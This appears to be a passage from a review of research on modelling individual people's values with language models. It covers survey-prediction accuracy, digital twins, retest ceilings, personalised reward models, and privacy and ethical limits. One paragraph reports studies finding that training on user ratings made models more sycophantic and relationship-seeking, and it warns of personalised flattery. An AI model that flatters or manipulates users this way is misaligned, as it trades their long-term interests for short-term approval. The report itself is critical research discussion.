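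Either demographics alone or 50 of the person's own answers brought GPT-4o to about 60 per cent. In both cases it would have done better by giving everyone the world's most common answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its scores are now out of date. The two methods that only count survey answers don't depend on any language model, so they are still useful for comparison. On the two-sided statements, finding a person's nearest matches among some 92,000 others gained about nine percentage points over ignoring who the person was.

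The small trained model did slightly better with far less data, learning each question from 1,600 people. The matching method reached only 70 per cent when it searched that many people. Models trained on one continent usually did best or second best on that continent, but a model trained on all continents matched or beat them on every one. Once a system has a person's own answers, specialising in their continent seems to add little.

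Later work has improved on these results only modestly. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 14 AI agents, each instructed to act as a sociologist, to turn a respondent's survey answers into a written profile. A model using these profiles reproduced 91 per cent of the answers, but the profiles already summarised those answers. When the researchers hid all the answers on one topic and had the model predict them from the rest, accuracy was 5.3 per cent higher than with Jiang and colleagues' plain statements.

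Newer models still predict people's answers poorly from demographics alone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, each respondent's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than a table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. They also exaggerated how well a label predicts a person's answers. Among Americans, political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers.

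Models can also make people look too similar overall. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six recent models predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 respondents, and the predictions varied much less than the real answers.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

No method could predict every answer correctly, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Suppose a woman says yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. The best prediction is "yes" every time, and it will be wrong one time in five. If she answers twice, her answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

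Agreement on a retest is therefore only an approximate ceiling on the accuracy of predictions. Suppose people give the same answer twice to 79.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If they are certain about some questions and answer the rest at random, no model can predict their answers with more than 79.5 per cent accuracy. If they are slightly unsure about all of them, a perfect model of their leanings could reach 88 per cent. These limits assume that people answer afresh each time. Remembering their first answers would make them look more consistent than they are, while changing their minds between the tests would make them look less consistent.

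For ratings on a scale, a predictor can explain at most the stable share of the variance in single answers, *t*/(*t* + *e*). Partial pooling gives one answer this same weight. With *t* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4, even perfect knowledge of what everyone really thinks would explain only 56 per cent of the variance.

The World Values Survey questions each respondent once, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 74 and 100 per cent a better method could close. Researchers have to question the same people again to find out.

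### Simulating people from interviews and surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitates each person, using different amounts of information about them. The table shows how often its answers matched theirs on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last column is calculated from the others, on a scale where 0 is the score from always guessing the most common answer and 100 per cent is the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later.

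| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Progress towards retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Both, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

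Demographics were almost useless, while the person's own account closed most of the gap in accuracy. A fifth of each interview was enough for much of this benefit, since accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript. Some of the success was retrieval, because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and they gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

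Interviews and surveys did not help predict how people behaved in the economic games. Simulations based on them were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. People were fairly consistent when they played again, differing from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. A system that learns values from what people say about themselves may therefore predict poorly what they do when money is at stake.

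A second group of studies was less encouraging. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions, including personality scales, ability tests, and experiments on biases in judgement, and repeated 88 of the questions later. They used the answers to build a "digital twin" of each person, a language model prompted to respond as that person would. They scored predictions by their distance from the real answer, so a guess one step off on a seven-point scale scored 83 per cent. The twins scored about 72 per cent, and people answering the same questions again scored 82 per cent.

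A score of nearly 72 out of 82 is less impressive than it sounds, because this kind of score rewards guesses near the middle. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) brought many of the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins scored 74.8 per cent. A model given only the person's demographics scored 74.6, one given no information about the person scored 73.4, and random answers scored 62.9. The average correlation between twins and their humans was only 0.20, though higher than the 0.15 for demographics alone.

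In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) worked out what the twins were missing by subtracting the average answer to each question, which left only each person's departure from it. In the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, 61 per cent of the variance in these departures was stable and 39 per cent was noise. Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low. The other 55 were specific to individual questions, as when someone likes opera more than most people do and camping less.

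The twins, which drew on hundreds of answers about other things, recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. In the partial pooling formula, these figures give a weight of 0.61 after one answer and 0.89 after five. Ahn and colleagues also found that giving everyone the average answer beat the twins on their original test, by 75.6 to 72.7 per cent.

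The results of the two groups of studies probably differ partly because the studies asked about different things. Opinions on politics, religion and family tend to go together, so knowing some of them helps predict the rest. Many of the Twin-2K-500 questions measured biases, which have little to do with anything else people reported about themselves. Even within that dataset, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on questions about whether someone supported a policy, and less than a hundredth on the other questions. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may have helped, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the 19 later studies.

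Training on other people's answers helps most when they have answered the same question. Ahn and colleagues tested a model trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in how individuals differed from the average in those experiments, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 new ones. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a similar result by Kim and Lee, whose model filled gaps in the General Social Survey well but was worse at predicting answers to questions that nobody had been asked. New questions come up constantly in an assistant's work, so it will often have to ask the person.

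### Reward models with a few numbers per person

The usual reward model gives each reply one score for everybody. To personalise it, developers could train a separate model for each user, but few users provide enough data. Several recent methods instead assume that people judge replies by the same features and differ only in how much each feature matters to them:

*r*ᵢ(A) = *w*ᵢ₁*f*₁(A) + *w*ᵢ₂*f*₂(A) + …

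Here *r*ᵢ(A) is the reward of reply A for person *i*. The features *f* are the same for everyone, and the weights *w* are specific to each person. Researchers call such a model low-rank because a few features account for everyone's preferences.

Suppose the features are warmth and brevity, and reply A is two points warmer than reply B but two points less brief. Ruth gives warmth a weight of 0.2 and brevity 0.8, so A's advantage for her is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she will choose A 23 per cent of the time. Ivan gives warmth 0.8 and brevity 0.2, so he will choose A 77 per cent of the time. Real features are learned from the training data and may not have such clear meanings.

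Since the features are already in place, the system only has to learn a new user's weights. *LoRe* (2025) does this from a few comparisons per person, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) from a few dozen. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 50 comparisons for each new user in one of its tests. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) saves the user effort by choosing pairs of replies that the model is still uncertain about. Asking Ruth to choose between a warm, brief reply and a cold, rambling one would reveal almost nothing about her weights.

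A person who cares about something outside the shared features will still get the wrong scores, however many comparisons they make. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model that predicts survey answers. The model gives each person a small adjustment to a set of shared patterns, plus a correction for whatever the patterns leave out. Trained on 20 to 40 answers per person, it outperforms earlier methods that store over a hundred times as many numbers for each person, or about 40 times as many if the correction is counted.

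Reward models could, at least in theory, predict individual preferences much better than they do. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), none was more than 76 per cent accurate, although near-perfect accuracy was possible on that test.

It is less clear that users would notice. Researchers usually test personalised models on simulated users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) instead invited back 530 of the people who had rated chatbot replies for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, one had a written description of the user, one had been trained further on everyone's pooled ratings, and one had learned from both the pooled ratings and the user's own.

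People preferred both of the retrained models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one. This may be because PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, and these were two years old. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a pooled model can personalise to some extent without being trained to, because what people ask about partly reveals what they want. So for ordinary conversation, most of the benefit came from learning what a varied group of people liked.

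### The case against modelling everyone

A system that knows a person's values well enough to serve them could also expose or exploit them. Jiang and colleagues point out that the data are deeply private and that someone could use a tailored system to manipulate people politically. A good model can also guess answers that a person has declined to give. The policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls for consent and monitoring because simulated individuals hold sensitive data and can imitate the people they are based on.

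One reply is that a system needs much less data than it could collect. When *t* is small, it needs no data from the person, and when *t* is large, a few direct answers are usually enough. Participants in PRISM-X also preferred systems that asked about their preferences to systems that inferred them from demographics or chat history. Still, consent cannot fully protect people if a model can guess their answers from those of similar people.

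Another danger is flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that retraining on people's ratings made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded this in the short term, but it may be bad for them over time. The pooled model had the same fault, so the cause is learning from immediate approval rather than personalisation. A personal model could still make this worse by learning which flattery works on each person. Developers could reduce the risk by asking people what they value separately from how much they enjoyed a reply. They could also let a user's values, including their politics, influence advice, such as which charity to support, but not statements of fact, such as whether a vaccine works.

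Personalisation can also hold people to preferences they have outgrown. A teenager who asks for cynical jokes may get them for years, and if the system offers nothing else, the teenager's choices will never show that their taste has changed. The system should therefore occasionally offer something different and give old answers less weight. If the correlation between people's true values when they answered and their true values now is 0.5, the weight on one old answer should fall from 0.56 to 0.28.

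What the system learned also matters. Someone who keeps choosing blunt replies may value honesty or just be in a hurry. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models learn the value behind a person's choices or a shallow preference that came with it. People can draw this distinction. In a check on the test, participants who knew which of two values a user preferred picked the option that expressed it 91 per cent of the time.

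The hardest objection is that some values should apply even to people who reject them. A man who thinks he is entitled to hit his wife may say so consistently, and partial pooling will correctly weight his answers heavily. But an accurate estimate of what he values is no reason to help him act on it. His wife's claim not to be hit doesn't depend on whether he agrees with it or how many people in their country do.

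Defenders of personalisation can accept this and let a person's values settle only how their own life goes. People will still dispute what counts as affecting others. Someone who cares about purity may feel wronged by what the neighbours do in private, and the neighbours will deny that it concerns anyone else. Data about either side can't show where the line belongs. People have to draw it together, and they can get it wrong, as many countries did when they made homosexuality a crime. A common rule therefore needs a better justification than the number of people who support it.

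### Sorting six questions

The table sorts six questions by what a system would need to learn. "Shared" means one answer works for everyone, "group-level" means the system has to know which group the person belongs to, and "individual" means it has to learn the answer from the person.

| Question | Class | Test that decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a severe wrong worse than a mild one? | Shared | Do nearly all individuals answer alike? | Yes, an estimated 98% in the African study |
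| May an assistant help someone track their partner in secret? | Shared | Does the harm fall on a person who has not agreed to it? | Yes, so the user's values cannot settle it |
| Does accepting a large gift put you in the giver's debt? | Group-level | Do groups differ while the members of each agree? | Probably, but nobody has counted |
| How should a village pay for its school? | Group-level | Must one arrangement cover all the members, and only them? | Yes |
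| Are impure acts worse than harmful ones? | Individual | Do members of the same group differ, after allowing for noise? | Yes, about 77% to 23% in the African study |
| Does this person want a sexual partner? | Individual | Would a wrong guess cost much more than asking? | Yes, though only about 1% have never felt sexual attraction |

The evidence for the question about gifts is the weakest, since it comes mainly from some Au and Gnau refusing generous offers in the ultimatum game. To confirm that the question is group-level, researchers would have to ask many individuals in several societies and find an intraclass correlation (ICC) close to 1. Few of the values in international surveys come close to that. The school is different because the villagers need a single arrangement for it, however much they disagree.

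For the last two questions, a system can compare the cost of asking with the cost of guessing. It should ask if

share of people the guess gets wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

If the system assumes that everyone considers impure acts worse, it will misjudge 23 per cent of people, so asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than about four times as bad as asking. If it assumes that everyone wants a sexual partner, it will misjudge about 1 per cent, so a mistake would have to be more than a hundred times as bad. Years of unwanted matchmaking could easily be that bad. The question is intrusive, though, so the system would do better to wait until the subject comes up. If the person then says no, it should check once more before concluding anything. With the error rate used earlier, one "no" means only a 16 per cent chance of a real exception, and a second raises it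 to 78 per cent.

The same question can belong to different classes in different countries. The best guess about whether a stranger would name obedience as an important quality in a child is "no" in both Australia and Pakistan, but that guess is right 82 per cent of the time in Australia and 51 per cent in Pakistan. An assistant giving advice about children could start from the common answer in Australia and correct itself if necessary, but in Pakistan it would have to ask each parent.
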